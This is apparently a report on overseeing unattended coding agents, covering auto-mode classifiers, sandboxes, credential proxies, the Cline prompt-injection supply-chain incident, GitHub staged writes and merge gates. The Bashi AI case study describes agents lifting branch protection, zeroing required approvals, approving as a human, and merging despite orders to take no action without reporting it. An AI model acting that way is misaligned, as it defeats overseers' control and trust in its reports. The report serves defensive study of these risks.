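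The study with 1,053 planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic paid testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the overall refusal rate, a person would have approved about 17 of the 20 harmful actions in the web shop example. However, the testers were not working on their own code, and a developer might be more careful with her own company's files.

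A person can also use a permission prompt to correct the agent's work. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that in the product's early days she read every prompt "extremely carefully" and often said no because the agent hadn't checked a particular file. The study of dangerous commands doesn't measure this kind of correction. A classifier can stop the web shop's agent from deleting a file, but it is unlikely to redirect the agent to the part of the code that sets the delivery charge.

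Wu also said that newer models need much less of this supervision, and that almost everyone at Anthropic now uses auto mode. Still, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that people redirect an agent when they can see what it intends to do, and that asking them to approve one command at a time is a poor way to get their input.

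The habit argument seems largely right about safety. For a typical user, the classifier probably stops more dangerous commands than permission prompts do. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In an unattended run, a developer mainly loses the chance to redirect the agent, but she can recover some of it before she leaves. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the problem and proposes changes without editing the code. The developer could read the plan for the invoice fix in the evening, correct it and then let the agent work overnight. She can't do this with a nightly scheduled run, because the agent picks its bug after everyone has gone home.

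## Isolation, credentials and changes held for checking

In the example of 1,000 runs, three or four harmful actions got past the second model. How much damage they do depends on where the agent runs, which internet addresses it can reach and which passwords it can use. A team can also make the agent request some changes rather than make them directly, so that a separate program checks each request before carrying it out.

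### Disposable machines and internet limits

Cloud products generally run the agent in an isolated virtual machine or container with its own files and network connection. If the web shop's agent deletes the wrong folder, it destroys only a copy, and the next run can start with a fresh copy from the repository.

Pushed branches, posted comments and leaked data remain after a new machine replaces the old one. So does the cache, a store of downloaded packages and other files that later runs reuse to save time. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, everyone with access to a Codex environment in a business account shares the same cache.

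Firewalls help prevent leaks by letting the agent reach only the addresses on an approved list. An agent that has read the shop's code then can't send it to an unknown website or read pages there, which also removes one source of prompt injection. Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive both their task and the material they work on as text and can't reliably tell the two apart.

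An approved address can still be dangerous. Most lists include package registries, where developers download shared code and almost anyone can publish it. Isolation can also fail outright. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test got past their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent with a shell can usually read whatever its machine stores, including configuration files, keys and logs. GitHub's *Under the hood* warns that a planted instruction could lead the agent to upload what it finds or encode it in a public comment. The safest arrangement is to run the agent on a machine that holds no secrets or other sensitive data.

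Stolen credentials are less useful if they expire quickly. GitHub gives each workflow run a temporary key, so a stolen one won't work a month later. Some package registries also accept a short-lived identity from a particular workflow, so the team doesn't need a permanent publishing password.

Another option is to remove the secrets before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases of a Codex cloud task. During setup, scripts can use the team's secrets, for example to download a private package. OpenAI then deletes the secrets and starts the agent. This works well when only the setup needs secrets, but an agent that has to test the invoices against a protected database can't log in.

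If the agent needs a service during the run, a separate program called a proxy can hold the credential. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which adds the credential and forwards the request. Anthropic handles GitHub access this way in its cloud sessions, so the user's GitHub credentials never reach the session's machine. OpenAI recommends a similar "credential broker" to developers who build their own agents.

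A proxy stops the agent from copying a password, but the agent can still use the password through the proxy. If the proxy forwards every push to every branch, the agent can overwrite the main branch without seeing the password. The proxy therefore needs rules about which requests to forward.

### The defaults in three cloud products

Copilot's cloud agent, Codex cloud and Claude Code on the web all restrict internet access unless someone changes the settings.

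| Product | Where the agent works | Internet access by default | Protection for credentials and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Virtual machine on GitHub Actions | Approved list that includes package registries | The agent can't run `git push`, and its changes go to one branch |
| Codex cloud | Container run by OpenAI | None once the agent starts | OpenAI removes secrets after setup |
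| Claude Code on the web | Virtual machine run by Anthropic | Approved list that includes package registries | GitHub credentials stay on Anthropic's servers |

Codex has the strictest default. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts get full internet access, and the agent then works offline. This is probably fine for the invoice bug, because the code and its packages are already on the machine. If the fix needs a new package, the agent can't download it. A team can turn internet access on, but OpenAI advises allowing only the necessary domains and request types, and always reviewing the agent's work log.

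The Copilot agent can download packages by default because GitHub's recommended list covers registries for twelve programming languages, operating system packages and download sites for test browsers. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request that shows the address and the command. The web shop's developer would see at nine that the agent had tried to contact an unknown site. With one of Anthropic's scheduled tasks, she would have to open the transcript to find out.

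GitHub says this firewall covers only programs that the agent starts from its shell, so outside tool servers and the team's setup steps can still reach any address. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may bypass the firewall.

The default environment for Claude Code on the web allows access to package registries and other approved domains, which Anthropic calls "Trusted" access. Scheduled tasks use the same environments. But this setting limits only the session's own network access, so an agent could still send the shop's data in a message through one of the user's connected services.

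Cursor gives its cloud agents internet access by default and lets them run every terminal command without asking (*Secrets & Network*). Each agent works on an isolated machine, and teams can restrict the addresses it reaches. The isolation protects the developer's own computer, but if internet access is left open, it does little to stop an agent from leaking the code it is working on.

### The Cline incident

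Cline makes an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a GitHub workflow in which Claude read each new issue and helped sort it. Less than two months later, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's software. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of the design choices that exposed the token.

Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and so could choose what it read. The agent could run shell commands, although sorting issues mostly means reading and labelling them. Rizwan compares this setup to giving every GitHub user a shell. The workflow had few permissions on GitHub and couldn't push code, and its machine was disposable, so the damage might have been confined to that workflow.

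However, the workflow shared a build cache with the nightly release workflow, which held the credentials for publishing Cline. Files that one workflow left in the cache could run in the other. Using a disposable machine didn't prevent this, because the cache remained after the machine was discarded.

If Cline had changed any one of these choices, a stranger probably could not have reached the release credentials by opening an issue. The general danger was already public knowledge. Seventeen days before Cline added its agent, *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported that the security company Aikido had found similar weaknesses affecting at least five Fortune 500 companies.

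Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported Cline's weakness privately on January 1, 2026. Over the next five weeks he tried email and a direct message to the chief executive, according to *Clinejection*, a post on his blog, adnanthekhan. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

Cline also began replacing the exposed credentials. It succeeded for two extension marketplaces, but for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, it deleted the wrong token. The management page that Cline checked showed no active tokens, even though the exposed token still worked. On February 10, Khan forwarded a message from an anonymous sender who claimed to have valid credentials. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

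At 11:26 UTC on February 17, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. According to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), the monitoring company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. By the time Cline released a clean version at 19:23, the bad one had been downloaded about 4,000 times. Automated builds download packages too, so we don't know how many people were affected. An unattended coding agent could also have installed the bad version, since the approved lists include registries like npm.

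Accounts differ on how serious this was. Rizwan calls OpenClaw legitimate software that poses no security risk. Likhith considers it dangerous to install without the user's knowledge, because it can run commands and read credentials. The Hacker News quotes Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, who rated the overall impact low because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. However, whoever held the token could have published something much more harmful.

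None of these accounts shows how the thief got the token. Rizwan explains how the issue-sorting agent could have led to the theft, but gives no evidence that it did. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly release workflow between January 31 and February 3, which suggests someone had tampered with the cache before Khan published anything. He thinks the issue-sorting agent is the most obvious way in, but says this is unclear. The thief's identity is also unknown. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the person "reportedly" exploited the workflow.

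Cline says any future agents of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. Its release workflows no longer use the cache, and it now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials tied to a workflow run. According to Likhith, Cline's earlier legitimate releases had already used such credentials, but the permanent token still worked. Short-lived credentials protect a team much less if an old permanent one remains valid.

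### How common such weaknesses are

Other projects have had vulnerabilities similar to Cline's. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) scanned 13,392 workflows that use AI building blocks. They confirmed 496 cases, in 440 repositories, where an outsider's text could influence the agent or a later step. That is about 3.7% of the workflows. Other people had already reported 153 of these cases, but the projects hadn't fixed them.

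The researchers confirmed the cases by reviewing the workflows, not by attacking the projects, so some may be hard to exploit in practice. But their scanner missed some weaknesses that other tools found. The 3.7% is therefore a rough estimate, and it applies only to workflows built from the components they studied.

They also found that only 21 of 1,033 reusable components let a team control who may start them. That figure overstates the problem, because just over 300 of the 1,033 do not use a language model, and the 21 include Anthropic's component, which alone appears in more than 5,000 of the workflows. But a team can set such a control to admit everyone, as Cline did.

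### How GitHub's agentic workflows handle a labelling run

An ordinary GitHub Actions job puts the agent, its tools and its credentials on one machine with no barriers between them. GitHub's agentic workflows spread the work over several jobs with different permissions. GitHub designed these workflows assuming that the agent will try to do things it shouldn't.

Suppose the web shop wants an agent to label new issues, with a limit of three labels per run. A developer writes a Markdown file, a plain text document with simple formatting, and puts the settings at the top:

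```
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    max: 3
```

Below the settings, she tells the agent in ordinary language to read the new issue and choose suitable labels, such as "bug", "billing" or "urgent".

**Compiling the file.** GitHub's *Security Architecture* lists what the compiler checks as it turns the Markdown into an Actions workflow. In strict mode, the default, it rejects any write permission for the agent's job and any network setting that uses wildcards. It also fixes the exact version of each outside component so that later changes to that component don't enter the workflow. Before each run, the software checks that nobody has altered the settings since the last compilation. Someone who can change the repository can still edit the file and compile it again.

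**Preparing the input.** When a colleague opens an issue about the double delivery charge, the first job checks whether she is allowed to start the workflow. The next job cleans the issue's text by removing links to unapproved sites, making hidden HTML comments visible and shortening anything over half a megabyte. This makes some attacks harder, but a planted instruction in plain English passes through unchanged.

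A separate filter controls which issues and comments the agent can look up during the run. In a public repository, by default the agent sees only what the project's owners, members and collaborators wrote. A team that wants an agent to sort strangers' bug reports has to relax the filter. The default may also be why OpenFeature's agent couldn't read its issue. The filter checks only the author of an issue, so if a member of the web shop's support staff pastes in a customer's email, the customer's text gets through.

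The agent works in a container with a read-only key. It can use most of the machine's compilers and other programs, but it can't alter them. A firewall limits its internet traffic to a list of approved domains. A proxy outside the container holds the key for the language model, and a gateway holds the credentials for any other tools. Code in the container could still run up a bill by sending requests to the model through the proxy, but it can't take the model key and use it elsewhere.

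The agent reads the issue and makes a separate request for each of three labels, "bug", "billing" and "urgent". Each time, the tool returns "success" and adds a line to a file, but nothing changes on GitHub yet. To open an issue and then refer to it elsewhere, an agent uses a temporary ID, which the software later replaces with the real issue number.

**Checking the requests.** After the agent stops, the software searches the agent's files for known secrets, masks any it finds and stores the files for the next job. In that job, a second agent looks for leaked credentials, malicious code and requested changes that fall outside the task. The second agent usually runs on the same AI engine as the first but has a security-focused prompt and no write permission. If it finds a threat, the workflow ends and GitHub makes none of the requested changes. A team can add ordinary security scanners to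 this job.

**Adding the labels.** A final job has permission to change issues but not code. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the job first verifies the format of each request, then counts the requests, cleans their text and confirms that they concern a permitted repository, in that order. It then adds the three labels.

Under the specification, if the agent had requested a fourth label, the job would have rejected the whole batch, leaving the issue with no labels even if all four were sensible. A badly formed request, by contrast, doesn't affect the others.

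Suppose the issue contains a planted instruction to change the shop's prices. The agent has no tool for changing code on GitHub and no credential that would let it do so another way, so the worst result on GitHub is three bad labels. But the three-label limit applies to each run, so someone who opened 100 such issues could cause 300 bad labels. If the team also limits each user to five runs an hour, one account could cause at most 15 bad labels an hour.

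GitHub takes a similar approach to the memory that agents keep between runs. Runs that accept less trusted input save their notes separately, and more trusted runs don't read them. Cline's build cache had no such separation. GitHub's rule doesn't cover build caches, so a team should still keep shared ones out of its release workflows.

### What staged writes can't catch

In a staged write, the agent can only request a change, such as these labels, and a more limited process carries it out. The checks can catch a request that has the wrong form or exceeds the limits, but they are much worse at catching one that is a bad idea.

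For example, the agent might label the report about delivery charges "duplicate" because it resembles an older one. If the team ignores duplicates, nobody looks at the report and customers keep paying twice. The specification acknowledges that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content even when it stays within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. GitHub also offers a preview mode, which shows the requested changes without making them. The web shop could use it for a week and compare the agent's labels with a person's before letting the labels take effect.

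Leaks can also get past the masking step, which matches only exact copies of registered secrets. It misses a password that nobody registered or that appears in another form. Private information, such as a customer's address, may not resemble a secret. An agent that can post comments can leak much more than one that only applies labels.

The second agent might catch some of these leaks, but it is often the same model as the first, so it may make the same mistakes. It also reads text that a planted instruction may already have influenced. The specification rates many of its protections as "high" or "medium" in effectiveness. These ratings are the designers' own judgments, so we can't compare them with the miss rates that Anthropic and OpenAI measured for their automated reviewers.

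The checks also don't cover what a change sets off. If the team alerts an engineer about every "urgent" issue, one wrong label can wake someone up. A label can also start another agent if the team has lifted GitHub's limit on one automated run triggering another.

One drawback of holding changes back is that the agent can't see the CI results and correct its work in the same run, because it has already stopped by the time GitHub opens its pull request. Before it stops, it can run tests in its container, but those may not include everything that CI checks.

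This matters more for the invoice fix than for labels. Suppose the agent removes the second delivery charge but accidentally drops the tax on the first. The pull request is within the limit, contains no secrets and doesn't look malicious, so the final job will open it. After that, only the shop's tests or the developer reviewing it can catch the mistake before it reaches customers.

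## Approval at merge time and what its record proves

When the web shop's developer decides at nine whether to merge the invoice fix, that one decision replaces all the approvals she would have given in a supervised run. In that run, she might have answered 20 prompts about narrow questions, such as whether the agent could edit a certain file. The merge decision is broader, and she has better evidence for it because the finished pull request shows both changed lines next to the old ones, along with the new test. But the pull request shows only changes to the code, so if the agent ran a strange command at 2:10 that left no trace there, she won't find it by reading the pull request.

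Vendors also treat the merge as the point where responsibility passes to the customer. In an interview for Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), GitHub vice president Marcelo Oliveira said that GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, while customers decide what gets merged.

### The merge gate

A team sets up a merge gate by protecting a branch, usually the main one. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, protection by default only stops people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history. The team has to turn on any other rules itself.

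One rule requires certain tests to pass before anyone can merge. GitHub also accepts a result of "skipped" or "neutral", so a required test that never ran can still satisfy the rule. Unless the team specifies which app's results count, any person or program with write access can report a test's result, so an agent with that access could report its own test as passed.

Tests can also pass on an outdated version of the code. Suppose a colleague changes how the shop calculates tax while the invoice fix is waiting. Each change might pass its tests alone, but the two might fail together. GitHub can require the branch to include the latest version of main before the merge, or a merge queue can test the combined code automatically.

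Another rule requires one or more approvals from people with write access. Authors can't approve their own pull requests, so an approval must come from a second account. For sensitive code, the team can require approval from a code owner, someone listed in a repository file as responsible for that code. A reviewer can also block a merge by requesting changes. If that reviewer isn't available, anyone with write access can dismiss the objection, though a team can restrict who may do so.

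An approval also needs to lapse when the code changes. Suppose a colleague approves the invoice fix and the agent then pushes another change. If the approval still counts, the new code can reach customers without anyone having read it. The Open Source Security Foundation warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* that an attacker could use this gap to add dangerous code just before a merge. GitHub can dismiss an approval whenever the proposed change differs from what the reviewer approved. Alternatively, a team can keep old approvals but require that someone other than whoever pushed the latest version approve it. GitHub considers dismissal safer for teams worried about someone slipping new content into an approved pull request.

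GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) announced another rule on September 9. The rule blocks a merge until a scan for passwords and keys has finished and someone has resolved every alert.

By default, none of these restrictions apply to administrators or to agents that use an administrator's login. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* close this gap by forbidding bypass of the pull request requirement. They also require at least one approval, passing tests on an up-to-date branch, dismissal of outdated approvals and a separate approval of the latest push.

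### GitHub's rules for its own agent

Copilot's cloud agent follows these rules and some extra ones. It leaves its drafts for a person to review and merge. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the requester's approval doesn't count towards the required number. If the web shop requires one approval, the developer who assigned the invoice bug to Copilot needs a colleague to approve the fix. Without this rule, she could approve a change she had requested herself, and the record would still show an author and a separate reviewer.

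When a Copilot automation opens a pull request, GitHub attributes it to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve it. This restriction helps only if the repository requires approvals. Otherwise, that person can merge Copilot's work without anyone else's approval.

CI also doesn't run on Copilot's pull requests until a person clicks to approve it, because the tests would run the agent's code on a machine that may have access to secrets. The agent may even have edited the workflow files that control the tests. GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project and asks a person to look at the changes first.

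This protection delays the test results. With the default settings, the web shop's developer would arrive at nine to find a pull request that CI hadn't tested, and she would have to click the button and wait for the tests to run.

Since March 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub Actions workflows run on Copilot coding agent's work without a person's approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* acknowledged that waiting for approval delays finding out whether Copilot's work passes its tests. Approval is still required by default, and GitHub warns in its current settings guide that skipping it may give unreviewed code write access to the repository or access to its secrets. A team that skips this approval still has a merge gate, but the agent's code runs before anyone has reviewed it.

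The ban on approving pull requests applies to Copilot's coding agent. Copilot code review, a separate product, can approve them, though this feature is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes a similar feature from Anthropic.

### What merge review doesn't cover

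A merge gate controls what enters a protected branch. An unattended agent can do several other things before the gate applies or without ever reaching it:

- It can post comments and messages. If the agent tells a customer that the shop has fixed the invoices, rejecting the pull request doesn't withdraw the message.
- It can send data out. If the agent has copied the shop's code to an outside address, the pull request may look perfectly normal.
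- Its code can run in tests that have access to secrets. This happens before the merge if an administrator has waived Copilot's CI click, or if another agent opens the pull request with a developer's personal token.
- It can merge into unprotected branches. If the team has protected only the main branch, an agent with write access can combine changes on the others without approval or passing tests.

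The developer can check some of this in the agent's log, which is linked from Copilot's commits. But by the time she reads it, the message has been sent and the tests have run, so she can only use it to limit the damage.

### The approvals at Bashi AI

Even when a change goes through the gate, an agent may give the approval. Bashi AI is a London startup that builds software for analyzing borrowers' financial documents. Its prospective clients wanted to know how it protects their confidential files, so it began preparing for SOC 2, an audit of a company's security and other controls. An auditor might pick any change and ask who approved it. Bashi AI planned to answer from its GitHub records, where every change should have an approval from someone other than its author.

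The engineering team consists of Adam Manji, the technical lead, and two software engineers. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined all 786 pull requests the company merged into its product repository between July 21 and October 16, 2026. He linked 657 of them to coding agents. Of these, 229 had explicit markers, and he included the other 428 because they came from his own account, which agents used for nearly all its pull requests.

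Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One coordinated the work and ran merges, another reviewed his colleagues' pull requests, and others built features. His computer held about 2,170 session files with activity between September 14 and October 16, or roughly 66 a day, so he is unlikely to have followed each session closely. The agents had no accounts of their own and used Manji's GitHub login, which could approve pull requests, merge them and change the branch protection.

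From October 3, GitHub enforced the gate for everyone, including administrators. Over the next two weeks, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch, not counting those from a bot that updates third-party packages. All 263 had a passing test and a valid approval from an account other than the author's.

Of these merges, 192 had an approval from an engineer's account. The other 71, or 27%, had only an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the code also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it, but GitHub showed one engineer's work approved by another.

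Manji decided some of those 71 changes himself and had a session relay his approval, and he left others to sessions that he had told to review critically. He didn't note which were which, so he can no longer tell them apart. In both cases, GitHub's record shows which account approved which version and when, but not whether a person made the decision.

The 192 approvals from engineers may not reflect a full human review either. One engineer told Manji that agents read the changes and draft the reviews, while the engineer checks their findings and decides what to post. Manji had no session records from the engineers' machines, so he couldn't check who submitted those approvals.

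The record can also misstate what a reviewer meant. On October 16, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged through Manji's account without the fix. To make the condition binding, the engineer would have had to request changes instead of approving.

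### How the study tested each merge

Manji didn't rely on GitHub's settings to tell him whether the gate had worked. He wrote a test that takes the final version of each pull request and checks two things in the records:

1. Before the merge, someone other than the author approved that exact version. The approval was that reviewer's latest verdict, and nobody had dismissed it.
2. The required test ran on that exact version, and finished and passed before the merge. If it ran several times, the last run to start before the merge counts.

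Suppose a colleague approves the web shop's invoice fix at 10:00, the agent pushes another change at 10:05, and someone merges at 10:06. The merge fails Manji's test because the approval was for the earlier version. It would also fail if the shop's tests did not pass until 10:10, after the merge.

| Period in 2026 | Merges, without the update bot | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 to September 27, while administrators could skip approval | 391 | 103 |
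| September 28 to October 2, gate in use but switched off for some merges | 59 | 41 |
| October 3 to 16, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| October 3 to 16, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

Most of the early failures came from missing approvals. The tests had passed before 379 of the first 391 merges, but 264 had no approval from a second account. Once GitHub enforced the rule for administrators too, the failures on the main branch stopped. This is good evidence that branch protection enforces its rules, but the 71 approvals submitted by agents also met the approval requirement.

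Dismissing outdated approvals made extra work for the team. From September 28, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the code had changed. In 29 of the 106 cases, the only change was an update from the main branch. Reviewers approved all but one of the 84 pull requests again before the merge. One engineer said re-approving an unchanged proposal took almost no effort, which suggests that the second approval adds little in such cases.

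### Seven merges in 58 seconds

All six failures after October 3 came from one command on October 14. Agents had built a website redesign as a stack of eight pull requests. The bottom one was based on the main branch, and each of the others was based on the branch of the one below it. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes.

The coordinating agent then merged the upper seven pull requests, one after another from the top, in 58 seconds. Each merge added code to the pull request below it, so six of the approvals no longer matched the versions the agent merged. The tests on those six versions started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. They all passed, but the results weren't available when the agent merged.

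The agent hadn't broken a rule, because the company protected only its main and production branches. The bottom pull request, which now contained 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, still had to meet the main branch's merge requirements. GitHub dismissed its old approval, the engineer approved the new version, and the tests passed before the pull request was merged.

Combining changes on working branches and checking the result once is sensible, but the resulting history could mislead an auditor. It would show seven merges by the technical lead, although an agent had planned and carried them out. It also wouldn't show whether the engineer had read the combined change as closely as its eight parts.

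### How agents got around the gate

Because the agents used an administrator's login, they could also change the merge rules. On September 25, one session removed the rule that bound administrators. It and its helper agents merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule more than two hours later. On September 29, a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Over the next two days, agents suspended enforcement for individual merges as part of an emergency security repair that the team had recorded.

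The 18 failures between September 28 and October 2 mostly came from these exceptions. Colleagues later approved 14 of those merges but never approved the other four. In the session records, Manji found only agents changing the protection settings, but those records wouldn't show changes a person made on GitHub's website.

With enforcement off, the agents' merge script was the only remaining check. On October 1, after a re-run of a failed job, the script read a summary status instead of the required test's result and merged four pull requests. Three had failed the test, and the test hadn't started on the fourth. The company's change log recorded all four as having passed. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the four changes may not have caused the failure. The script now reads the required test's result for the specific version being merged.

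Written instructions didn't reliably stop the agents either. On August 19, Manji's team started an agent to do research and explicitly told it to report back and take no action. The agent merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report didn't mention this, so the team found out from a routine query.

The team turned corrections like this into standing rules for later sessions to read. Of the 45 corrections it wrote between September 21 and October 8, software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven. The other 35 existed only as text. The exact split is uncertain because Manji used a model to help sort them and no second person checked the result.

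### How far the findings apply

The 27% comes from one startup with three engineers and one repository, and the fully enforced period lasted only two weeks, so the figure isn't an estimate for other companies. It would be zero on a team whose lead personally approves everything and could reach 100% on one that hands all approvals to agents.

Manji also studied his own work. He directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and manages the two engineers who answered his questions. Claude helped analyze the data and write the paper. Some dates and causes come from a change log that agents helped write and that recorded the four failed merges as passing. He checked the results for individual merges against GitHub's own records, which are much stronger evidence, but no outside auditor has examined any of it.

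The main finding follows from how accounts work, so it needs less support than a percentage would. Any program that holds a person's login can approve as that person, and GitHub records the approval like any other. This matters beyond private audits. According to a Japanese-language post by GitLab, a GitHub competitor, a US Department of War instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026 requires human approval for AI-written changes to functions that are critical for security or safety. A supplier set up like Bashi AI couldn't prove from its approval records alone that it had complied.

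### Separate accounts and named approvers

Manji's main proposal is to give each agent role its own account, so that the records at least distinguish agents from people. Separate accounts aren't enough by themselves, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews. One agent could still approve another agent's work.

The team therefore also needs a rule about whose approvals count. Manji suggests listing only people in the code-owners file and requiring a code owner to approve each change. Agents could still comment or submit approvals, but only a listed person's approval would meet the requirement. This works only if the people on the list keep their logins away from the agents. If Bashi AI had used such a list while the sessions still worked through Manji's account, all 71 approvals could have counted as his.

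He would also let only people change the protection settings, so an agent could still push code and merge approved changes but could not suspend the approval rule. He also proposes that someone other than the last person to push approve the latest version, and that teams protect intermediate branches if merges into them need evidence. Running his two-part test on a schedule would reveal any merge that bypassed these rules. For the 786 pull requests, the test needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub.

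Products differ in whose account an agent uses. Commits and pull requests from Anthropic's scheduled tasks carry the name of the person who created the task. In Claude Tag, a beta product that lets a team give Claude work from a chat channel, Claude opens pull requests under its own name, according to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*. GitLab's *Composite identity* describes a key that combines the agent's account with the identity of the person who made the request, so the agent can do only what both are allowed to do. Scheduled automations are an exception because they run without a human user.

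If the agent has its own account and is the author of the invoice fix, the developer who requested the fix may count as an independent reviewer. GitHub prevents this for Copilot by not counting her approval. GitLab prevents it by always naming the human as the author, even when the agent's account makes the request, according to *Composite Identity*, a guide for its own programmers. A team using another agent on GitHub should test whether the requester can provide the only approval.

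Once agents have their own accounts, a team can write approval rules for them. GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* proposes requiring two human approvals when an AI account wrote part of a change, and one otherwise. Separate accounts also make it possible to relax approval requirements. GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* describes a feature that lets chosen automated accounts skip approval policies.

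Labels that platforms add to their own agents' work are less useful here. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in November that other programs can identify Copilot's reviews through explicit fields in the data. Those fields wouldn't have revealed the 71 approvals at Bashi AI, because Claude Code made them through a person's account.

Manji hasn't tested most of his proposals. Three days after the study ended, his agents still used his account and the intermediate branches were still unprotected. He planned to make the main changes before the audit and to tell the auditor about the approvals that agents had submitted. The approvals were few enough that he could have given them himself, since 71 merges in two weeks is about five a day. By October 16, 43 of the 71 changes had been released to production.

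## How closely people review agents' pull requests

A merge gate can require an approval without ensuring that the reviewer reads the code. A colleague at the web shop might spend half an hour checking the invoice fix against past orders, or might approve it after seeing that the tests passed. GitHub records the same approval either way. Researchers therefore look for other traces of review, such as comments, requests for changes and corrections the reviewer made before the merge. Most of them study public repositories, where anyone can read the discussion.

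### The AIDev dataset

Many of these studies use the collection from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. The pull requests come from 116,211 repositories, and the collection ends on August 1, 2025.

For most of its pull requests, AIDev has only basic details, such as the title, the dates and whether the project merged the change. Research on review mainly uses a curated set of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to repositories they like and which roughly measure popularity. This set includes the comments, the reviewers' verdicts and the history of each change.

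AIDev covers only public repositories, and a company team may discuss a change in chat or in person, where researchers can't see the discussion. The agents date from mid-2025 or earlier, and both the models and the products have changed a great deal since. The dataset also doesn't record whether anyone was watching when the agent wrote the code, so some of the pull requests probably come from supervised sessions.

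### Merge rates and reasons for rejection

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined closed pull requests from AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. Of the remaining 9,799, 63% were merged.

| Agent | Closed pull requests | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 788 | 563 | 71% |
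| OpenAI Codex | 3,989 | 2,834 | 71% |
| Claude Code | 213 | 130 | 61% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,429 | 839 | 59% |
| Devin | 3,380 | 1,813 | 54% |

The agents worked in different projects and on different tasks, so this isn't a ranking of their ability. Rejection rates also depend on when someone opens the pull request. A team that opens it as soon as the agent starts will have more rejections than one that waits until a developer has seen and liked the result, even if the code is equally good.

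Peralta and colleagues read 353 of the rejected pull requests to find out why they had failed. In 36% of them, the agent's work had a visible fault, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31% failed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another change or being left untouched for a long time. For the remaining 33%, the researchers found no reason, often because someone had closed the pull request without a comment. Peralta and colleagues call their whole set "human-reviewed", which seems too strong given how many pull requests in it were closed this way.

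Other researchers classify the rejections differently. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that one group found most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. Another group found that faults in how the code worked were the main reason among rejected pull requests with review comments, but most rejected pull requests had no comments on the code itself. Rejection rates also vary. *VeeReview* (2026) cites 46% for agents' proposed fixes in AIDev, compared with 37% in Peralta and colleagues' set of all kinds of changes.

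So a rejection is often weak evidence about the code, and a merge can be just as hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 28 of them the agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer added corrections before the merge. In 288, or 79%, they saw neither. Either the agent got these changes right the first time or nobody checked them closely enough to find a problem. Reviewers had visibly helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of the 167 from Codex, which had the higher merge rate.

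For this reason, a merge rate doesn't measure how good the pull requests are or how carefully people review them. Suppose two teams each receive 100 pull requests from the same agent, and 30 of each team's 100 contain a serious mistake. The first team reads them all and merges the 70 good ones, so its merge rate is 70%. The second team merges all 100 without reading them, so its merge rate is 100%, even though 30 of the pull requests it merged contain serious mistakes.

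### How many pull requests nobody reviews

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked for comments on the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's curated set. They found no recorded review on 61%, comments only from AI agents on 23%, and comments from people on the remaining 16%.

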